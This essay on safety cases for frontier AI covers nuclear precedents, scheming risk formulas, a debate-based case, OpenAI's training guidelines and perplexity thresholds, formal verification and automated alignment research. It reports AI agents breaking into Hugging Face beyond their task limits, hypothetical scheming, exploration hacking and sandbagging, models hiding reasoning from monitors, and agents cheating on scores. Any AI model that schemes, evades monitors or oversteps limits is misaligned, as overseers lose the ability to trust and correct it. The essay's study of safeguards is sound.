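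## What argument would show that a system is safe enough to build?

A company with good test results, a strong sandbox and some evidence from inside a model still has to explain why these are enough to go ahead. In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, companies do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to write safety cases for frontier models. Writing one makes a company state what it is relying on, though it does not supply missing knowledge.

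### The safety case in older industries

The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). It spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Until then, regulators had mostly told companies which design rules to follow. The accidents suggested that a company could follow every rule without working out what might go wrong at its own plant.

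Suppose a company wants to run a nuclear reactor. Its top claim might be that no foreseeable fault will release a dangerous amount of radiation. The company divides this into sub-claims, for instance that the control rods will drop into place and stop the nuclear reaction even if the power fails, and that pumps will keep cooling the fuel afterwards. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as drop tests or heat calculations, and a reason to think the evidence is sufficient. The company also states its assumptions, such as the highest flood the plant might face.

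Those assumptions matter as much as the evidence. Engineers had prepared the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan for a tsunami of less than six metres, but the one that struck in March 2011 was about 14 metres high. It flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar case for an AI model that anyone can use online. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which they define with a numerical limit. Each sub-claim is that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability, and the evidence comes from the company's tests, outside testers and experts who helped choose the abilities. The case allows for a year of improvement from better tools and instructions after release, and the company has to write a new case once the model improves more than that. Reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them, and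 showing that the company ran the best available tests is not enough to do that.

A safety case can have all these parts and still leave out the most important dangers. Between 2001 and 2005, engineers prepared a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the engineers had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

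### Three ways to argue that an AI system is safe

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments an AI developer could make that a system is safe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as sandboxes and monitoring would prevent one, or that the system would not cause one even if it could. They add that developers might eventually rely on the judgement of AI advisers, but someone would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy.

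Buhl and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability for present systems, and to need one of the other arguments once systems have much more dangerous abilities. A formula shows why. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider systems that "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They write the risk as

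P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes).

They warn that anyone who put numbers into this today would probably get them badly wrong, but invented numbers show how the burden moves. Suppose a company wants the total to be no more than one in 10,000. For a weak model it might estimate a 1% chance that the model can scheme, a 10% chance that it will if it can, and a 10% chance that scheming would lead to harm:

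0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Now suppose a much stronger model is certainly capable of scheming, and no safeguard could stop it from causing harm if it did. Two of the three factors are then 1, so the company has to show that the chance of the model scheming is at most one in 10,000, whereas 10% was low enough for the weak model.

Evidence of that kind is the hardest to get. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered two possible sources of it and thought the science too immature for either to be the main support of a safety case. The first is testing, which might catch any scheming before release if the model does not recognise the tests. The second is knowledge of which kinds of training produce scheming, which would require at least part of a theory of training.

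Developers can no longer argue that their systems are incapable of some kinds of harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company could hardly claim that its models were unable to attack a real business. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during training, but it relies more on alignment as a model gets wider access. The safety argument therefore depends increasingly on alignment, both over the life of a single model and from one generation to the next.

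### A sketch based on debate

One of the most detailed attempts to argue that a capable system would not cause harm is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, the method in which two AI systems argue about an answer to help a person judge it. It then goes on training the agent while it works. The case depends on four claims:

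1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues did not say they had proved these claims. To show that the agent has become good at debate, a company would need some guarantee that the agent tried a wide enough range of arguments in training. Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the approach that would succeed, could leave the agent worse at debate than its scores suggest.

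A well-known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater could win by supporting a false conclusion with a thousand-step argument containing one error that neither side can find. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake but cannot point to it, so the judge cannot tell who is right. Human judges may also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and training would then reward an agent for exploiting them.

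Continued training could keep the agent honest only if it corrected new bad habits faster than they did damage, so the case also requires the agent's work to tolerate errors. A company can accept an occasional lie if the agent would have to falsify hundreds of results to ruin a research project, but not if one dishonest act would let it copy itself to machines outside the company's control. The sketch therefore applies much better to an agent doing research that people can check over time than to a system facing what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

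### A case for an imagined training run

These arguments mostly concern models that already exist. Suppose instead that a company wants to start a reinforcement learning run that will teach a model to complete month-long software projects. Its top claim is that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company. The table shows sub-claims that might support that claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What it rests on |
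|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Inspection of the network; failed escape attempts by the previous model | Containment |
| Staff can stop an escape attempt in time | Planted attempts that the monitors caught; drills of the automatic pause | Containment, measured by tests |
| The model does not try to get round its safeguards | Tests of versions saved during the run | Tests |
| If it planned to do so, its reasoning would show the plan | Models with known plans, whose reasoning people have read | Tests and understanding |
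| Training does not reward getting round safeguards | Review of the tasks and graders | Understanding |
| The model will not gain a dangerous ability between one check and the next | Records of earlier runs | Understanding |

Apollo Research is now examining claims close to some of these. In November, it agreed to spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will check whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can get them to do it, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

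Before the run starts, there are no saved versions to test, so the company can only promise to test them later and to stop if the results are bad. Its safety case is therefore partly a plan, which works only if nothing disastrous happens before a check. This condition is the last claim in the table, and earlier runs are good evidence for it only if the new run resembles them.

The containment claims depend on understanding too. The previous model failed to escape, but the company expects the new one to be more capable. Suppose 1% of the new model's escape attempts would get through the sandbox and the monitors would miss 5% of all attempts. If these failures are unrelated, one attempt in 2,000 will succeed unnoticed. But if a model skilled enough to get through the sandbox can also fool the monitors half the time, the figure is one in 200. The company can't tell which estimate is closer without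 knowing why each safeguard fails.

### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI published its own first guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the paper calls that "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity that makes AI harder to assess than an aircraft or a reactor.

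The documents have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several such measures. Staff and AI agents look for faulty tasks that a model could exploit to get a high score. Developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if it does so too often. Automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real reasons. Versions of the model from the run try to break out of the sandbox. The company also keeps unalterable records of what its agents do.

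According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, another member of staff then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, which the training team must answer. The case goes to a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Senior staff are accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that staff should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, including generating data for other models or grading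 them.

The dissenting report is a sensible response to what went wrong with the Nimrod, where the people involved had already made up their minds. It also resembles the "red team" that Ord wished the atomic bomb's physicists had used. But its author works for the company that wants to do the training, and so does everyone with a veto. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff as well. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for tactical reasons. He thinks a company that did everything on the list would be far ahead of current practice but still not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

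### Safe by design, or safe because nothing went wrong?

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, make a more basic criticism, that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, a safety case starts when development begins and continues until the system goes out of use. In AI, most authors write about whether to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing dead birds into it are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases mostly argue that a model is safe because testers did not find it doing anything dangerous.

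Feakins and colleagues also criticise the arguments themselves. One published example attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. Another proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, although companies adopted them partly to get away from such standards. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had already argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

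The criticism applies to some proposals more than others. Balesni and colleagues said their arguments should cover a system's whole life, since a scheming model could do harm before release, and Buhl and colleagues noted that in some industries the safety case exists before the system does. OpenAI's September guidelines also cover choices made during training, but they leave out pretraining, which produces most of a model's underlying ability.

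AI developers also find it harder to do what Feakins and colleagues recommend. Engine designers can make safe choices early because they know how a thicker blade or a different alloy will behave. An AI developer can remove texts about biological weapons from the training data and reasonably expect the model to know less about those weapons, but nobody knows which choice of data or tasks would ensure that a model never deceives its users. An argument from design therefore needs a theory of training, which the field lacks. This is probably one reason AI researchers write about tests instead.

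### Measuring intelligence by prediction

In November OpenAI proposed rules that would also apply to pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay Pachocki published on the 22nd, argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining and that later training mostly draws them out. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

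If a text has N pieces, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece before seeing it, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave the right piece a probability of 1/2 and then 1/4 would have a log-perplexity of about 1.04 and a perplexity of about 2.8. Roughly speaking, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

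Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. The perplexities in the table are based on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
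| 0.76 | 2.14 | Unnamed | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | Unknown |

The changes look small, but Pachocki thinks they correspond to large differences in ability. He expects further transformative abilities in the last range but says he does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He also expects models to recognise tests more often and the main ways of checking alignment to get worse. He thinks that as early as 2027 AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining, like the recent rush in mathematics, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

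Perplexity has an advantage for deciding whether to build a system, because developers can forecast it before training. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final score on the company's internal code using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A limit on perplexity could therefore rule out a training run before it began. It would also account for better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

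But forecasting a model's perplexity does not show what the model will be able to do. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that a company could know a planned model's score to two decimal places and still not know whether the model could break into other companies' computers.

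The measure can also miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart and models became far more capable in that time. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which, as Pachocki says, do not improve perplexity. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

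Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company uses its own test data and way of splitting text. If a company splits words into smaller pieces, each piece is usually easier to predict, so its model gets a better score without being any smarter. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and already split text the same way, so the model's score of 0.819 can be compared directly with OpenAI's. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which does not depend on how the text is split. Another difficulty is that some of any text is unpredictable, so there is a limit to how good a score can get, and nobody knows what it is. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence, so limits would have to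 be set closer together.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two proposals, Anews reported. The first was to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as people become more confident in safety methods and as human abilities grow. The second was to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, measured by perplexity and other tests.

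To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to meet a criterion based on monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Pachocki suggests a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the progress he has in mind.

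This partly adopts the understanding-first view, because developers would have to stop at a certain level of ability until a specific scientific problem was solved. But monitorability would show only that people could detect a model's misconduct, not that the model had no inclination to it, so in Clymer and colleagues' terms it mainly supports an argument from control. Detection would not be enough if a system could do irreversible harm before anyone responded.

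OpenAI did not say how reliable monitoring would have to be to pass the first threshold. It also did not name the other tests or say who would enforce the limits. It said only that applying the standards would require some judgement.

It also did not explain how to measure superintelligence "relative to people". Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, can't do this directly, because people are poor at that task. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure AI passed people years ago, yet nobody would call GPT-3 a superintelligence. A limit relative to people would need another scale that also works for abilities no person has.

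### Asking for a guarantee

Whoever reviews a safety case or applies a threshold still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes replacing as much of that judgement as possible with mathematics. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Where the verifier can't produce an absolute proof, it might prove a bound such as

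P(the system violates S, according to W) ≤ ε,

where S is the specification, W the world model and ε a small number.

Suppose an AI system manages an electricity grid. The world model would describe how power flows through the lines and how demand can change. The specification might require that no line carry more than its safe load. The verifier would try to prove that the system's decisions keep every line within its limit under all the conditions in the world model.

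Proving this about a large neural network would run into the difficulties that Gross and colleagues had with tiny ones. But an AI system that nobody understands could write a short control program, and the verifier could check only the program. People would then need to understand the world the program acts on instead of the AI system. This helps with an electricity grid, because engineers understand grids much better than they understand large neural networks.

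Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification is a poor tradeoff for the dangers people worry about most. A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Nobody has a model of the human body or of society detailed enough to prove that a given molecule or message will do no harm. Even with such a model, people would have to measure the present state of the world precisely enough to use it. Others can easily check a proof about software, but to check a claim about a physical machine, someone has to inspect the machine and keep inspecting it. Dickson also doubted that AI would help enough with any of this before it became dangerous.

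Supporters of guaranteed safety accept that every guarantee depends on its world model, but argue that the model doesn't have to be complete. It can be pessimistic, as the physicists' calculation about igniting the atmosphere was, and cover a range of possibilities where people are unsure. While the system is running, sensors can check the model against the world, and a simple backup can take over if the two disagree. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have also proposed starting with things people design themselves, such as computer chips that run only approved programs, because engineers can make these easy to verify, unlike the human body.

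Verified software shows that a proof can provide strong protection but is limited by its assumptions. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as specified. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. When the US defence research agency DARPA later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter, professional hackers who already had access to one part of the helicopter's software could not get into the parts that flew it. But the proof depends on the processor working correctly, and no proof about software alone could have ruled out Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018. These flaws affected most modern processors and could let a program read data it should not be able to access.

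Dickson's doubts about help from AI now look too strong in one respect. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models have settled a series of open mathematical questions, so finding proofs may soon take much less work than it did for seL4. This does not help in the same way with world models, because a proof cannot establish that a model of the human body is accurate; someone has to compare the model with real bodies.

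The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began to fund this approach in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The plan was to develop the mathematical tools, use advanced AI to build world models and proofs, and test the result on practical problems such as balancing an electricity grid. People can state fairly exactly what they want from a grid. A specification for a general-purpose agent would be much harder to write, because it would have to define harm for every task anyone might give the agent.

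## Can AI systems supply the missing understanding?

MIRI expects the science needed to build superintelligence safely to take people several generations. If people working alone would take that long, or could never finish, they may need strong AI's help to meet a requirement that understanding come first. That AI would have to be capable enough to do research that people have failed to do, but people would have to decide how far to trust it before they had the science needed to judge.

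### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of generalisation without more powerful AI. He concludes that developers have to observe a model to find out how it behaves in new conditions, and writes that being able to check alignment methods empirically is arguably even more important at present than the methods themselves. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face obeyed a rule against tricking people into helping them but broke other limits on their task. OpenAI could not have predicted from any existing theory which limits the agents would obey.

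OpenAI's main way of checking has been to read the chain of thought. The company tries not to score this reasoning in training, so that a model has no incentive to keep a plan to cheat out of it. OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users at release, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) still described such monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

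By September 2026 Pachocki thought OpenAI could rely less and less on reading models' written reasoning to monitor them. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and because developers have to supervise many of those messages, the reasoning is no longer clearly separate from what training rewards. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. He hopes to combine reading the written reasoning with monitors that have access to the network's internal activity, but he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

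The theory is missing, and the main substitute for it is getting weaker. Pachocki proposes directing the automation of AI research towards alignment. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics specifically, but that automated alignment research and AI's growing role in its own development are more urgent. He wants developers to steer that process so that alignment and monitoring keep pace, and to coordinate a slowdown when they don't. This plan relies on models whose own alignment is uncertain and whose reasoning is becoming harder for people to see.

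### What became of Superalignment

OpenAI had announced an earlier version of the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far and gave it four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. They aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the money and the attention but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

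The team published its first research paper that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023). To imitate people supervising a superintelligence, the researchers had a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervise the training of GPT-4. On language tasks, their best method produced a model that performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below GPT-4's full ability.

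Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team didn't last long enough to show whether the idea works, but its closure is a reason to doubt that a company racing its competitors will keep funding such research.

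### A test on ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic tested a modest form of automated alignment research. They asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find a training method that reduced how often a small open model showed one of ten known failures, such as deception, flattery or obeying instructions hidden in a document.

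Five agents worked on each failure at the same time, for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, propose a method and write it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the score for the others to build on. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. If a model scored b on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method had closed a fraction

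c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

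For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. An automated auditor that held simulated conversations with the models also found improvement in almost every case. The results did not generalise when agents trained against only one benchmark.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, after up to eight hours' work on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could keep revising and their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the human ideas were not revised. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human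 idea than when they chose their own direction.

They also had a weaker model help align a stronger one, which is close to what the Superalignment team had planned. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, it brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would do on other tests.

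Chen and colleagues say that their results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and that these measurements only approximate misconduct in real use. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Pachocki says can weaken a model's good character. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. Monitors caught these cases, but the agents made little effort to hide them, and an agent that tried harder to cheat might tamper with the scoring.

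The agents found training methods that worked, but they didn't have to explain why the methods worked. Such methods could usefully make a model safer in the conditions that the tests represent, but they don't supply the theory of training that the understanding-first view requires. The agents also need someone to notice a failure and build a benchmark for it first, so they have no target when a failure is new or very rare.

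### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no score to improve. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

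The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable. The agents' judgement was much worse. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and gave up on each within 14 hours, after small tests on unsuitable data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had about 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In alignment research, an agent that reasoned this way could look for six signs of deception, find none and conclude that a model was honest.

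Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Companies have since released stronger models, but the weakness in judgement had probably not disappeared by November, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

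### Can people check research they could not have done?

Leike argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute. If alignment research is like this, people could recognise a good theory they would never have found themselves, and automated research could give them the understanding they lack.

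The rejected papers give this some support. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. The human graders had also spent months on the same questions, and there will be no such graders if AI systems produce a theory that no person could have produced.

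In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding how much an honesty test on today's model shows about a more capable one.

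Training an agent on such judgements could make its mistakes harder to find. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes and reviewers would notice 90 of them. Training removes 80 of those 90 but none of the ten they would miss. The agent's work then looks much better, but reviewers notice only half of its 20 remaining mistakes and still miss the same ten.

Studies that are each correct can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Ten studies that find no sign of scheming are much weaker evidence if they all share a mistaken assumption, as with repeated tests of one kind. AI systems trained in the same way may share more assumptions than human researchers do, and they can produce far more studies than anyone has time to compare.

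Scientists have often held wrong ideas for decades and then corrected them. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Albert Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers might discover a similar mistake only after a company has released a misaligned system. Even if Leike is right that checking work is easier than producing it, people might still not check well enough to catch the mistake in time.

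### Where the plan could fail

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is probably much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that it would do the remaining research much faster than people could. The table lists the main ways he thinks the plan could fail, alongside the evidence so far.

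| How the plan could fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI cannot do research at this level | It did well with a score to aim at, but not on two open questions |
| AI secretly sabotages its work or holds back its best ideas | Neither study reported this, though some agents cheated |
| People cannot tell good research from bad | Nobody has tested this on research beyond human ability |
| There are too few examples and experts to train AI for the work | Alignment is a young field |
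| Time, money or computing power runs out | OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team within a year |
| Research at the level of human experts is not enough | Unknown |

People can judge some types of research better than others. Carlsmith is most confident in their ability to judge work that aims to improve a number, as in Anthropic's study, and fairly confident when it comes to ordinary science, where they can test predictions or check proofs. He is much less confident about what he calls conceptual research, where experiments and proofs don't help much and people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. His main example is philosophy, where he notes that people have a poor record of reaching agreement. He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

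In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader replied that ordinary science depends on concepts too. The reader had found two measurements of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both numbers. The reader thought one experiment had measured something else, a possibility someone had to think of before anyone could test it. If an AI system points out such a mistake, people can usually check it, but they can't easily confirm a report that nothing is missing.

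Carlsmith answered that his distinction concerns how people evaluate ideas, not how they come up with them. Relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it. He thought that companies would have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at noticing such mistakes, because every science needs this. However, he agreed with another reader that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can measure capability and try again after a failure, so automation could speed up capability research more than alignment research. He therefore considers it extremely important to limit how fast AI becomes more capable, even if automated alignment research succeeds.

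Pachocki's plan is also partly circular. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to get good work from AI on questions that people judge badly. The first is to train it on questions people can judge and rely on its good judgement carrying over to the others. But predicting whether it will carry over requires an understanding of generalisation, which Pachocki hopes AI will help provide. The second is to break a hard question into easier ones, as in debate. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of this kind cannot properly combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Two of the colleagues, Irving and Buhl, also helped write the safety case based on debate.

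People could test much of a theory of generalisation without trusting the AI system that proposed it, so relying on AI for this understanding is not entirely circular. They could work out what the theory predicts about thousands of small models, train those models in ways the system had not seen, and compare the results with the predictions. Most of this would be ordinary science in Carlsmith's sense. AI could therefore supply much of the missing science, but people would still have to judge whether the theory also holds on the first critical try, and MIRI and its critics disagree about that judgement.

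### An AI system that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants AI to help with this research without acting on goals of its own. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would only explain observations and answer questions. That June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop it.

One part of the system would propose theories and give each a weight according to how well it explains the data. Another part would use all the theories to answer questions. If D is the data, X a question, Y a possible answer and T a theory, the probability of the answer is

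P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose a developer asks whether a planned training run would produce a model that resists being switched off. A theory with 90% of the weight puts the chance at 1%, and one with the other 10% puts it at 60%. The combined answer is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069,

or about 7%. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would have answered 1%.

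Today's assistants learn to imitate people and to please them. The Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and would not assume that the sentence is true. Researchers could use the system to study whether and how superintelligence could be built safely. It could also check an ordinary agent's proposed actions, estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking any for which that chance exceeds a set limit.

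The main doubt is whether a system without goals can be useful enough for this research. Researchers have to choose experiments and decide when to abandon an approach, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did this badly. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could rank experiments by how much each would help researchers choose between theories. If people then make every decision, the work may go more slowly than at companies that use agents. If a program instead repeatedly queries the system for the action that would best achieve some goal, and then carries out that action, the program and the system together are an agent.

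The Scientist AI would also be a trained neural network, so developers would need some assurance that training had not given it unintended goals. Bengio expects its probabilities to become more accurate as it gets more computing power. People could check this on questions whose answers they later learn, but they would have to trust its forecast for the first critical try.

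## How much risk may remain, and what does waiting cost?

Even with the best theory and forecasts, there would still be some chance that people lose control of a superintelligence. Anyone who proposes to build one has to say how much risk is acceptable. They also have to consider what people lose while waiting for the risk to fall to that level, since people lose more if it takes fifty years than if it takes five.

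### Limits for reactors and for AI

Regulators of dangerous industries often state the risk they will accept as a number. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that a nuclear reactor in the United States must have less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to its core. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met this standard, a core would suffer damage about every 23 years. People can accept that rate because a damaged core need not hurt anyone. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the fuel melted, but the building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radiation.

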